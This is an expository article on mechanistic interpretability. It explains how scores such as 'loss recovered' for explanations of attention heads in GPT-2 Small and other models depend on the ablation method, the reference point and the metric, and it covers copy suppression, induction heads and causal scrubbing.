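# Measuring what fraction of an attention head's effect a mechanistic explanation accounts for

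## Attention heads and what it means to explain one

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design in which units called attention heads move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, often study one head at a time and report what percentage of its effect their explanation accounts for. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) reported that a single mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the impact of one head in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model has twelve layers of twelve heads, and this head is L10H7, meaning layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero.

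The researchers calculated the 77 per cent figure by deleting everything L10H7 does except the mechanism they proposed, and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. They divided that by how far the predictions move when the head's own contribution is removed entirely, and subtracted the result from one. The figure therefore compares the effects of two deletions, and its meaning depends on how one makes the deletions and measures their effects. It does not mean that the description fits 77 words out of every hundred, or that anyone has understood 77 per cent of the head's parameters.

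### Predictions, loss and KL divergence

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. At every position the model outputs one number per vocabulary item, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one, so lowering a single token's logit raises the probability of all the others. A head can therefore help the model by lowering the logit of a wrong answer, without raising the logit of the right one.

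Cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, is −log p(correct token), averaged over positions. It is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report, in the published version of their paper, an average loss of 3.047 for GPT-2 Small on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of the model's training text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 21 would have the same loss.

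KL divergence compares two whole distributions and ignores which token was correct. With P for the intact model's probabilities and Q for the probabilities after an intervention,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model gives "war" 0.6 and "love" 0.3, and that an intervention changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.09 whatever the next word is. The loss rises by 0.41 if the next word is "war" and falls by 0.51 if it is "love". Both measures are common. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, score a damaged model against the intact model's predictions and note that many researchers use the correct labels instead.

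### The residual stream and the parts of a head

Each token position in the model has a vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. The vector starts as an embedding of the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still uses this description, for models of up to four billion parameters. Besides the heads, each layer contains an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time.

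The heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the stream, so one can take a single head's contribution out of the sum and examine it. Consider a head writing to destination position i. It multiplies the residual vector xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector xⱼ at each source position j (every position up to and including i) by W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each source, and a softmax over the sources turns the scores into attention probabilities Aᵢⱼ. Meanwhile two further matrices, W_V and W_O, convert each source vector into a result vector rⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ, which is what that source would contribute if it received all of the head's attention. The head's output is the weighted sum

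hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ rⱼ

The matrices act only in pairs. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines which source tokens the head attends to, and W_O and W_V form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes after attending. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The split also lets a researcher delete part of a head's effect, either by removing one source token's contribution and keeping the rest, or by keeping the attention pattern and only the component of each result vector along a single direction.

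A head can attend strongly to a token and still have little effect. Its attention probabilities over source tokens must sum to one even when no source token is useful, and many heads then attend mostly to a default token whose value vector is small.

### Reading a head's effect on the output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. Each row of this matrix is the unembedding vector of one token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final residual vector. A head raises the logit of "love" if it adds a vector pointing along the unembedding vector for "love", and lowers it if the vector it adds points in the opposite direction.

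The same multiplication works on any earlier state of the stream, or on one head's output alone. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 as the logit lens. Applied to the residual stream as it enters layer 10, it gives a rough guess at what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The guess is rough because a layer can store information in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output, and the results from early layers are often nonsense.

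An attention head affects the model's output both directly and indirectly. Its direct effect runs through the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any later layer. Its indirect effect runs through later heads and MLP blocks that read the head's output. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", separates the two. To measure the direct effect, one runs the model normally and replaces the head's output with a substitute only at the very end. To measure the indirect effect, one makes the replacement at the head itself, so that later layers receive the substitute, and restores the original output at the end. Making the replacement at the head and leaving it in place gives the total effect. The results varied considerably with the effect measured. With one kind of substitute, the score for succession was 33 per cent by the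 direct effect, 5.8 per cent by the indirect effect and 30 per cent by the total.

L10H7 affects loss mainly through its direct path. McDougall and colleagues found that cutting this path raised GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, while cutting the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. They then explained only the direct effect. Both increases are tiny compared with the total loss of about 3, so even a large percentage of this head's effect is a small amount of loss.

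### Three ways to delete something

Ablation means replacing an activation in a model with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to the value the model produces on another, randomly chosen input.

None of these replacements is neutral. Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it a default. An average may be a vector that no real input produces, and a resampled activation carries information about the wrong text. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing is the disruption that the replacement value itself causes downstream. To estimate how much of the harm is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement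 that does the least damage, a method they called optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must complete sentences with the correct one of two names. For the median head or MLP block, the damage under the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling. By this estimate, spoofing causes most of the damage measured with the usual methods.

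Li and Subramani found less cause for concern. When they removed whole sets of heads and MLP blocks, accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 across their tasks. The two findings are compatible because a high correlation shows that the methods rank deletions in largely the same order of damage, while a single head's score also depends on the size of the damage.

### An induction head and a copy-suppression head

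The main examples are two kinds of head that do nearly opposite things. Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred. For example, GPT-2 splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head predicts "ley". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

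On the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at the first "ley" also contains the information that "urs" came before. At the second "urs", the query of the later head, the induction head, matches the key at the first "ley" because, as Elhage and colleagues describe, that key comes from the token one step back. The QK circuit directs attention there, and the OV circuit copies "ley" into the output and raises its logit. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

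The rule does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this by giving a two-layer model random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually follow which are useless on such text. Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as any head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and increases that token's predicted probability. A head can meet this definition without using the two-head mechanism, so the explanation of how it works internally still has to be tested.

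L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, suppresses the copying of earlier tokens. McDougall and colleagues describe how, in "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict a repeat of "love", and L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and writes against its unembedding vector. This lowers the logit of "love" and raises the probability of "war". In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head similarly suppresses a third "Adobe", making "passwords" more likely.

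In the QK circuit, an induction head's query carries the current token, while L10H7's query carries the model's provisional prediction for the next token. The OV circuits differ mainly in sign, since an induction head promotes the token it attends to and L10H7 demotes it.

### The general form of the score

Every score for an explanation of this kind has the same shape:

score = 1 − (damage when only the explanation is kept) / (damage when the head is removed)

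The score is 1, or 100 per cent, if keeping only the proposed mechanism leaves the output unchanged, 0 if it does as much harm as removing the head, and negative if it does more. Scores reported as "loss recovered" fit the same formula. Let L be the intact model's loss, L_kept the loss with only the proposed mechanism kept, and L_removed the loss without the head. The share of the gap that the mechanism closes is (L_removed − L_kept) / (L_removed − L), which equals 1 − (L_kept − L) / (L_removed − L).

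The formula leaves three choices to the researcher. The first is what to put in place of the deleted part, since a zero, a mean and a resampled activation damage the model by different amounts. The second is which damaged model counts as 0 per cent. A worse reference model makes the denominator larger, which raises the score of any explanation. The third is whether to measure damage as a rise in loss or as a KL divergence.

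An explanation's score can depend on whether the damage is averaged across positions in a text before or after scoring. For example, removing the head might do 0.100 of damage at one position, where keeping the explanation does 0.010, while both figures are 0.001 at another position. Averaging the damage first and then dividing gives a score of 89 per cent. Scoring each position first gives 90 per cent and 0 per cent, an average of 45 per cent. McDougall and colleagues use the first method, which weights each position by how much the head matters there.

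Researchers also choose which text to measure the head on, and an explanation of an induction head that covers only matching can score very differently depending on that choice. On repeated random tokens, the head can find a match at almost every position after the first pass, while on ordinary web pages it may find none for long stretches.

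## Loss recovered under ablation

Loss recovered is the share of a loss gap that an explanation closes. The reference point, the damaged model that counts as 0 per cent explained, need not be the model without the head, so the general formula puts the reference model's loss, L_ref, in place of L_removed:

loss recovered = (L_ref − L_kept) / (L_ref − L)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 on some text. Removing one head raises the loss to 3.20, while removing everything in that head except the proposed mechanism raises it only to 3.05. Keeping the mechanism prevents 0.15 of the 0.20 increase, so the explanation recovers 75 per cent of the loss. These numbers are invented, and the increases are large for a single head.

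### Scores below zero and above 100 per cent

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. If the loss with only the mechanism kept were 3.26, the score would be −30 per cent, because keeping only the mechanism would raise the loss more than removing the whole head. This can happen when two parts of a head normally offset each other and only one is kept. If the loss were 2.98, the score would be 110 per cent, because the deleted part of the head had been making predictions on this text slightly worse.

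Scores above 100 per cent occur in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores for small sets of neurons on 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, on a scale where 1 means the set reproduces the full model's prediction. With 20 neurons kept, the scores averaged 1.01. A set can score above 1 when the remaining neurons, taken together, suppress the target word. An explanation can also score exactly 100 per cent despite large omissions, if it leaves out helpful and harmful parts whose effects cancel.

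Removing heads can improve a model, which makes the denominator negative. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. With one group removed, its score on the AIME'24 mathematics competition rose from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent, while its score on another, AMC, fell from 81.9 to 78.3. AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so the rise is four more correct answers and may be partly chance. But the formula gives misleading scores whenever ablation lowers the loss. If the intact loss is 3.00, the reference loss 2.95 and the loss under the explanation 3.05, the explanation scores 200 per cent even though it makes the model worse.

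Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the measure in 2022 together with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should not matter. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and describes it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. It works for that purpose because, once L and L_ref are fixed, the score falls linearly as L_kept rises, so it ranks competing explanations exactly as their losses do. The percentage also adds a sense of scale, which comes entirely from the reference point.

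### Choosing the reference point

In their appendix, Redwood's researchers set the reference point by shuffling the labels, so that each of the model's outputs is scored against the correct answer to another, randomly chosen example. They want to explain why the model makes its guesses, and they reason that someone with no idea could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. As they note, the shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess made without information, because a shuffled model is as confident as the original but about the wrong examples.

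In the worked example, a shuffled loss might be about 11. (A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.82.) Using that as the baseline raises the same explanation's score from 75 per cent to (11 − 3.05) / (11 − 3.00), or 99.4 per cent. Removing the head scores 97.5 per cent on this scale, so a complete explanation of the head would score only 2.5 percentage points higher than no explanation. For L10H7 the difference would be about a tenth of a point, since GPT-2 Small with the head's direct path cut would still recover 99.87 per cent of the loss.

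Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a much closer reference point, the model with those heads resampled. Percentages from that study and from the appendix's definition have the same name, but 0% corresponds to a different loss in each, so comparing them requires the original losses.

A reference point between these two is the model with all its components ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same normalised formula for circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out one task. Its zero is the model's output when every node is set to its average. That zero is reasonable for a claim about how the whole model performs a task, but for a claim about one head it has the same defect as shuffling. The other heads and MLP blocks account for most of the difference between the zero and the intact model, and an explanation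 of one head gets credit for all of it.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers applied the shuffled reference point to a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings it has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99 per cent. With shuffled labels the loss is 4.30 and the accuracy is 61 per cent.

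Their explanation assigned a job to each of three heads. Two check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that every opening parenthesis is later closed. This version had a loss of 0.30 and recovered 93 per cent. The researchers then added claims about what information reaches each head and how the model represents it. The most detailed version had a loss of 1.22.

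About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, and a constant guess of 26 per cent, which ignores the input, has a loss of 0.573, lower than the final explanation's 1.22. The researchers conceded this in a comment, which gives two scores for the final explanation, 80 and 72 per cent. The right one for a loss of 1.22 is 72, as in their table of results, since (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) is 0.716. A score of 80 per cent would correspond to a loss of about 0.86, and any explanation of this model that scores below about 87 per cent has a higher loss than the constant guess. If the constant guess were the reference point, the final explanation would score −113 per cent.

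The researchers argued that reaching even this loss is meaningful, because the model is very confident and causal scrubbing preserves the variance of its outputs. They expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs, with a simple linear fit to the labels, would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, but they did not report running the fit. Their accuracy figures give this prediction some support. The scrubbed model classified 82 per cent of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" gets about 74 per cent. Its errors were few, but they added a lot to the loss. If nearly all of the loss came from the 18 per cent of strings it got wrong, it typically gave the right answer a probability of roughly one in a thousand on those strings.

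So the explanation preserves information about which strings are balanced, unlike the constant guess. But a reader who sees only "72 per cent" would not suspect that ignoring the input gives a lower loss. The researchers agreed that they should have included the constant guess in the table. A participant in the same discussion added that nobody should expect others to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

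### Choosing the replacement value

If the reference point is the model with a head removed, L_ref depends on what the researchers put in the head's place. L_kept also depends on this choice, because keeping only the mechanism means replacing everything else in the head.

Redwood's researchers prefer resampling ablation to zero and mean ablation. One of their three arguments is that replacing activations with zeros or means takes the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way. For example, if a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, a value that no input produces. Training has not shaped what the later layers do with such a value.

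They also argue that the effect on measured performance is then partly accidental. Their example is a model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher numbers when one component is held at its average. Suppose the component is irrelevant to the data at hand. Mean ablation still makes it look useful if the model tends to guess too high, because the ablation raises its error, but improves performance if the model tends to guess too low.

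The remaining argument is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model may depend on. Redwood's researchers imagine a model with three modules that normally uses M1 and M2. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off, and has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance barely drops and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the model a plausible signal about the wrong input, and performance drops significantly. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

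Li and Janson would draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. They judge a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it, which here is almost full performance. The extra damage under resampling is spoofing, which they do not count towards importance. The disagreement is about which claim the ablation should test. Resampling, unlike zeroing, refutes an explanation that implies M2's value makes no difference. The fallback to M3 is good evidence against the claim that the model needs M2.

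Resampling also requires choosing how many other inputs to draw activations from. If an explanation treats four activations as unimportant, their replacements can all come from one other input, or from two or four. According to Redwood's appendix, all of these choices are reasonable and correspond to subtly different hypotheses. Drawing the activations independently permits more swaps, so it tests a more specific claim. In the induction-head study, the researchers used a single other text for each text they scored.

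Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own method, uses the least damaging constant:

a* = argmin_a E[ℓ(M_a(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on a random input X, M_a(X) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and ℓ measures the loss of one against the other. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than a*. If a method draws its replacement at random, as resampling does, its expected damage is the average of the damage each value would do as a constant, which can't be below the minimum. Zero and the mean are constants, so the result covers them too. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

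To check optimal ablation, they compared it with an ablation designed for one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task they also used to estimate spoofing. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The tailored ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with other names, which removes the information about the names and little else. Across heads and MLP blocks, the damage under optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the damage under the tailored ablation, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These figures come from one task in one model, and they measure only how similarly the ablations rank components, while an accurate percentage also depends on getting the size of the damage right.

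The score's denominator is the damage from removing the head, so a smaller estimate of that damage shrinks it. If the median ratio of optimal-ablation damage to resampling damage, 17.7 per cent, held for the head in the worked example, removing the head would raise the loss by 0.035 instead of 0.20. If keeping only the mechanism still raised the loss by 0.05, the score would fall from 75 per cent to −41 per cent.

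But the researchers would also have to replace the deleted parts of the head with their own best constant, which changes the numerator. The score would be 29 per cent if that cut the damage from 0.05 to 0.025, but it would stay at 75 per cent if the damage fell by the same factor as the denominator fell. A gentler ablation can therefore raise or lower the fraction explained, and the researchers can't tell which from the denominator alone, so they have to run both ablations again.

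### Six choices and one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices change the score of a fixed explanation. Their main case is a circuit for the IOI task that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. It consists of a set of heads, the connections between them, and the token positions where each one matters.

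Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent. They took the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, with everything outside the circuit ablated, and divided it by the same difference in the intact model. The zero of this scale is a model with no preference between the two names. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into such a test:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
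|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks; queries, keys and values separately; neurons; learned features | Heads |
| Component | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (that output as one later component receives it) or a branch (one full path from input to output) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Resampled, zero, mean or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified |
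| Direction | Damage a run on the normal prompt, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

They compared the methods of seven published studies and found no two alike.

Changing one choice at a time could raise or lower the circuit's score. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. Resampling instead of averaging clearly lowered it for nodes, but the drop for edges was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, also lowered it. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, which ablated edges at specified positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

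Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged for mean ablation, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per sentence template. It also depended on the order of the two names in the sentence. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure than averaging the logit differences first. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, as expected when the intact model hardly prefers either name and the denominator is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

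Miller and colleagues argue against choosing one ablation as the most accurate and discarding the rest. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zeroing destroys the information and the model fails. An earlier study treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, then marked down three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same ablation the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

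On this view, the ablation helps define the task. Zeroing tests for everything the model needs to name the right person, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves the mechanism for outputting a name in place and tests only the choice between names. Likewise, if researchers replace a single head's output with its average over web text, the constant part remains in both the numerator and the denominator, so the percentage covers only the part that varies.

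Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim when the claim is specific, so an explanation in terms of edges should get an edge-level test. They see no clearly correct option for the other choices and ask researchers to describe exactly what they did.

### Sensitivity in work from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same sensitivity in other models, sometimes with larger effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, which is what induction heads do. The proposed core consisted of the connections common to all the conditions they tested. When they kept only those connections intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they kept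 every outgoing connection of any component in the core, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 0.85 in the largest model, so nearly all of its accuracy in the second test came from connections outside the core.

The replacement value mattered as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues took connections they had found using words of one particular frequency, added them to the core, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model the gain was 0.756 under resampling, 0.141 under mean ablation and 0.004 under zero ablation. Zero ablation had pushed the larger models close to chance, where hardly any addition could help, so the 0.004 is not evidence that the added connections are useless. The connections helped slightly more on words of the frequency used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant under resampling and disappeared under zero ablation, so the researchers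 attributed it to the resampling.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ablated the same heads using eight replacement methods. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and looked for heads through which the counts influence its choice between two answers. They measured the fraction of this influence that disappears when the heads are ablated, aiming for at least 0.85. The heads mattered under every method, but each of the four sets they tested fell below 0.85 under at least one, with lowest scores of 0.81, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.71.

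The choice of replacement value can also change how heads rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It reports how well different rankings identify these heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. The conditional method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement value may therefore come from ablating heads one at a time in a model that can compensate.

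The choice of replacement value matters little when ablation removes an effect completely. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies heads that let a model learn off-by-one addition from a prompt in which every answer is one too high. Ablating these heads with zeros, means or values tailored to each example reduced the model's accuracy on off-by-one answers to 0 per cent in every case, and the model always gave the ordinary sum instead.

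Li and Subramani, who found that zero and mean ablation rank deletions in nearly the same order, also compared the sizes of the effects. They took the accuracy a model loses when a task's circuit is ablated, subtracted the loss from ablating a random set of the same size, and divided the result by the model's original accuracy. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the average was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. Individual cases could differ more than the average did. For example, with one way of selecting neurons in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, the figure was 0.49 with zeros and 0.36 with means, about a quarter lower.

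Tests that keep only the heads identified by an explanation may be more fragile than tests that delete them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to low-resource languages, reports that keep-only scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads scored higher than the proposed circuit when kept alone for several languages, even though deleting that set did much less damage than deleting the circuit. One possible reason given in the paper is that zeroing the remaining heads removed interference, which can raise the score even if the kept heads don't perform the task.

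Mean ablation remains in use partly because stricter tests are hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained to have very few connections, so that their circuits are easier to read. In early experiments, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was, on its own, much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper defends mean ablation on the grounds that moving a model off its usual distribution should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the resulting scores are more likely to be too low than too high. This answers part of Redwood's objection, but it covers the damage left when researchers keep only the explanation. In a score for a single head, the same kind of harm also inflates the damage from removing the head, which is the denominator, and a larger denominator raises the percentage of loss recovered.

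## Causal scrubbing of induction-head explanations

Most ablation tests delete what an explanation leaves out and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Causal scrubbing also changes the parts the explanation covers, replacing their activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In 2022, Redwood's researchers applied it to two induction heads in a small language model. The standard account of induction heads recovered 35 per cent of the loss, and it recovered 89 per cent after five refinements.

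### How the procedure works

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from a behaviour measured as an average over a dataset, usually a model's loss on a set of texts. Their explanation of the behaviour has three parts. G is a graph of the model's computation, with a node for each intermediate result and an edge wherever one result feeds into another. I is a graph of what they think the model is computing. The correspondence c matches each node of I to a node of G, and if two nodes of I share an edge, their matches in G must too. They consider any node of G without a match in I unimportant for the behaviour.

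They can draw G in any way that gives the same output as the model on every input. For example, they can split the residual stream into one term per head, or rewrite an activation a as b + (a − b), where b is the value they expect and a − b is the error. They can then match b to a node of I and leave the error unmatched.

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the method with a toy network that takes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C read the input, and node D reads A, B and C. Suppose the explanation is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether either is, while C and the third number do not matter. Under this explanation, A's activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are interchangeable, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

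In an ordinary run every node reads the same input, so changing the second number for A would change it for B as well. The researchers avoid this by giving every path from input to output its own copy of the input, which turns the graph into a tree. Each copy can then hold a different example. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw a random example from the dataset as the reference, and start at the output node.
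2. Look at the nodes that feed directly into the current one. For each that has a match in I, draw a random example on which the match has the same value as on the reference.
3. Move to that node with the new example as its reference, and repeat from step 2 until you reach the input.
4. For the feeding nodes without a match in I, draw one random example from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
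5. Calculate the current node's activation from this mixture and pass it on towards the output.

The researchers average the loss over many runs and compare it with the intact model's loss. If the explanation is right, the two should be about equal. A single run can mix many examples. Runs testing the most detailed explanation of Redwood's parenthesis checker used up to 51 each: four for each of two heads, 42 for the third head (one per position in the string), and one for everything else.

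For every node of I, causal scrubbing keeps the values from the nodes that feed it in the same joint distribution as on real data. Chan and colleagues prove that, among all ways of choosing the copied inputs that meet this condition, causal scrubbing has the highest entropy, so it preserves no correlations beyond those the explanation requires.

The swaps have to be exact, which limits what researchers can test. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, they might want to swap in an activation from an input where the quantity is nearly the same, but the algorithm requires it to be identical. The dataset also has to contain such inputs. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a web text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at three others. There is probably only one such text, so the only permitted swap replaces an activation with itself, which doesn't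 test the claim.

Most later tests of circuits are simpler than causal scrubbing. As Miller and colleagues describe, causal scrubbing resamples activations both inside and outside the proposed circuit, and it tests an account of what each node represents. The now standard approach tests only whether a component or path matters for the task.

### Shlegeris's reading of the result

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later regretted that the team had presented it as a test of explanations. He prefers to say that it computes a prediction. Once researchers have written down both graphs and the correspondence, their explanation implies that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average output unchanged. They can then compare this prediction with the model's behavior, and a mismatch counts against the explanation.

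On this reading, the predicted score is 100 per cent for every explanation, however detailed or vague. A score of 35 per cent means that the prediction failed and shows by how much, in units set by the reference point. It does not mean that the explanation is 35 per cent true. The explanation also implies many weaker predictions, one for each smaller set of swaps, and some of these may be nearly right.

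Shlegeris called the full set of swaps a particularly aggressive prediction, but was somewhat unsure whether it is always the most aggressive one. One could instead search the permitted swaps for the set that does the most harm. Shlegeris argued that this is equivalent to letting an adversary propose a second explanation and scrubbing with only the swaps that both explanations permit. The search would make it harder for gains on some inputs to hide losses on others.

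### The model and its induction heads

Redwood's researchers studied a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, a third as many as GPT-2 Small's. The model was trained on OpenWebText, and the researchers scored it on held-out passages of 300 tokens.

The researchers found the induction heads by looking at attention patterns on the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence. In the first layer, head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes to the current token or the start of the text. The researchers called 1.5 and 1.6 induction heads for simplicity, noting that they probably do more than induction.

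To measure what the two heads contribute, the researchers ran them on a different, randomly chosen text and the rest of the model on the real one. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the whole effect to be explained. They report every later result as the percentage of this effect that an explanation restores, so one percentage point is about 0.0005 of loss.

The induction experiments use only part of the causal scrubbing algorithm. Every node of I reproduces the value of its match in G, so the researchers claimed only which paths carry information that matters, not what the values represent. Each real text is paired with another text. Important paths receive the real text, and unimportant paths receive the other one. The researchers kept the same pairing in every experiment, which makes comparisons between explanations less noisy.

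### Choosing text where induction helps

The researchers did not score the model on every token. They wanted positions where induction is likely to be useful, so they compared two simple ways of predicting the next token B from the current token A. One was a bigram model, which uses only how often B follows A in the corpus. The other started from the bigram probability and adjusted it for what had happened earlier in the same text:

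P(B | A) = σ( log [P_bigram(B | A) / P_bigram(not B | A)] + β(m − n) )

Here m is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, n is the number followed by something else, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers put A on a list if the adjustment lowered the average loss after A by at least a small threshold. They then scored the model only where the current token was on the list.

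The filter looks only at the current token, so it keeps positions where the listed token has not occurred before and positions where it has occurred but is now followed by a different token. According to *Causal scrubbing*, the researchers wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction as well as how it carries induction out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used a stricter filter on a two-layer Redwood model of the same design, scoring only the second B in sequences of the form A, B, …, A, B, where induction gives the right answer. Scores on those positions don't measure how well an explanation accounts for the head's behaviour when copying would be a mistake.

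Redwood's researchers reported that scoring on all tokens lowers the loss recovered, but did not say by how much. A drop would be expected if the heads have other functions on other text. The researchers point out that scoring on a subset is equivalent to testing a weaker claim, which covers only the listed tokens, on all tokens. The percentages below are therefore scores for an explanation of two heads on favourable text. The researchers guessed that choosing the list differently would give similar results.

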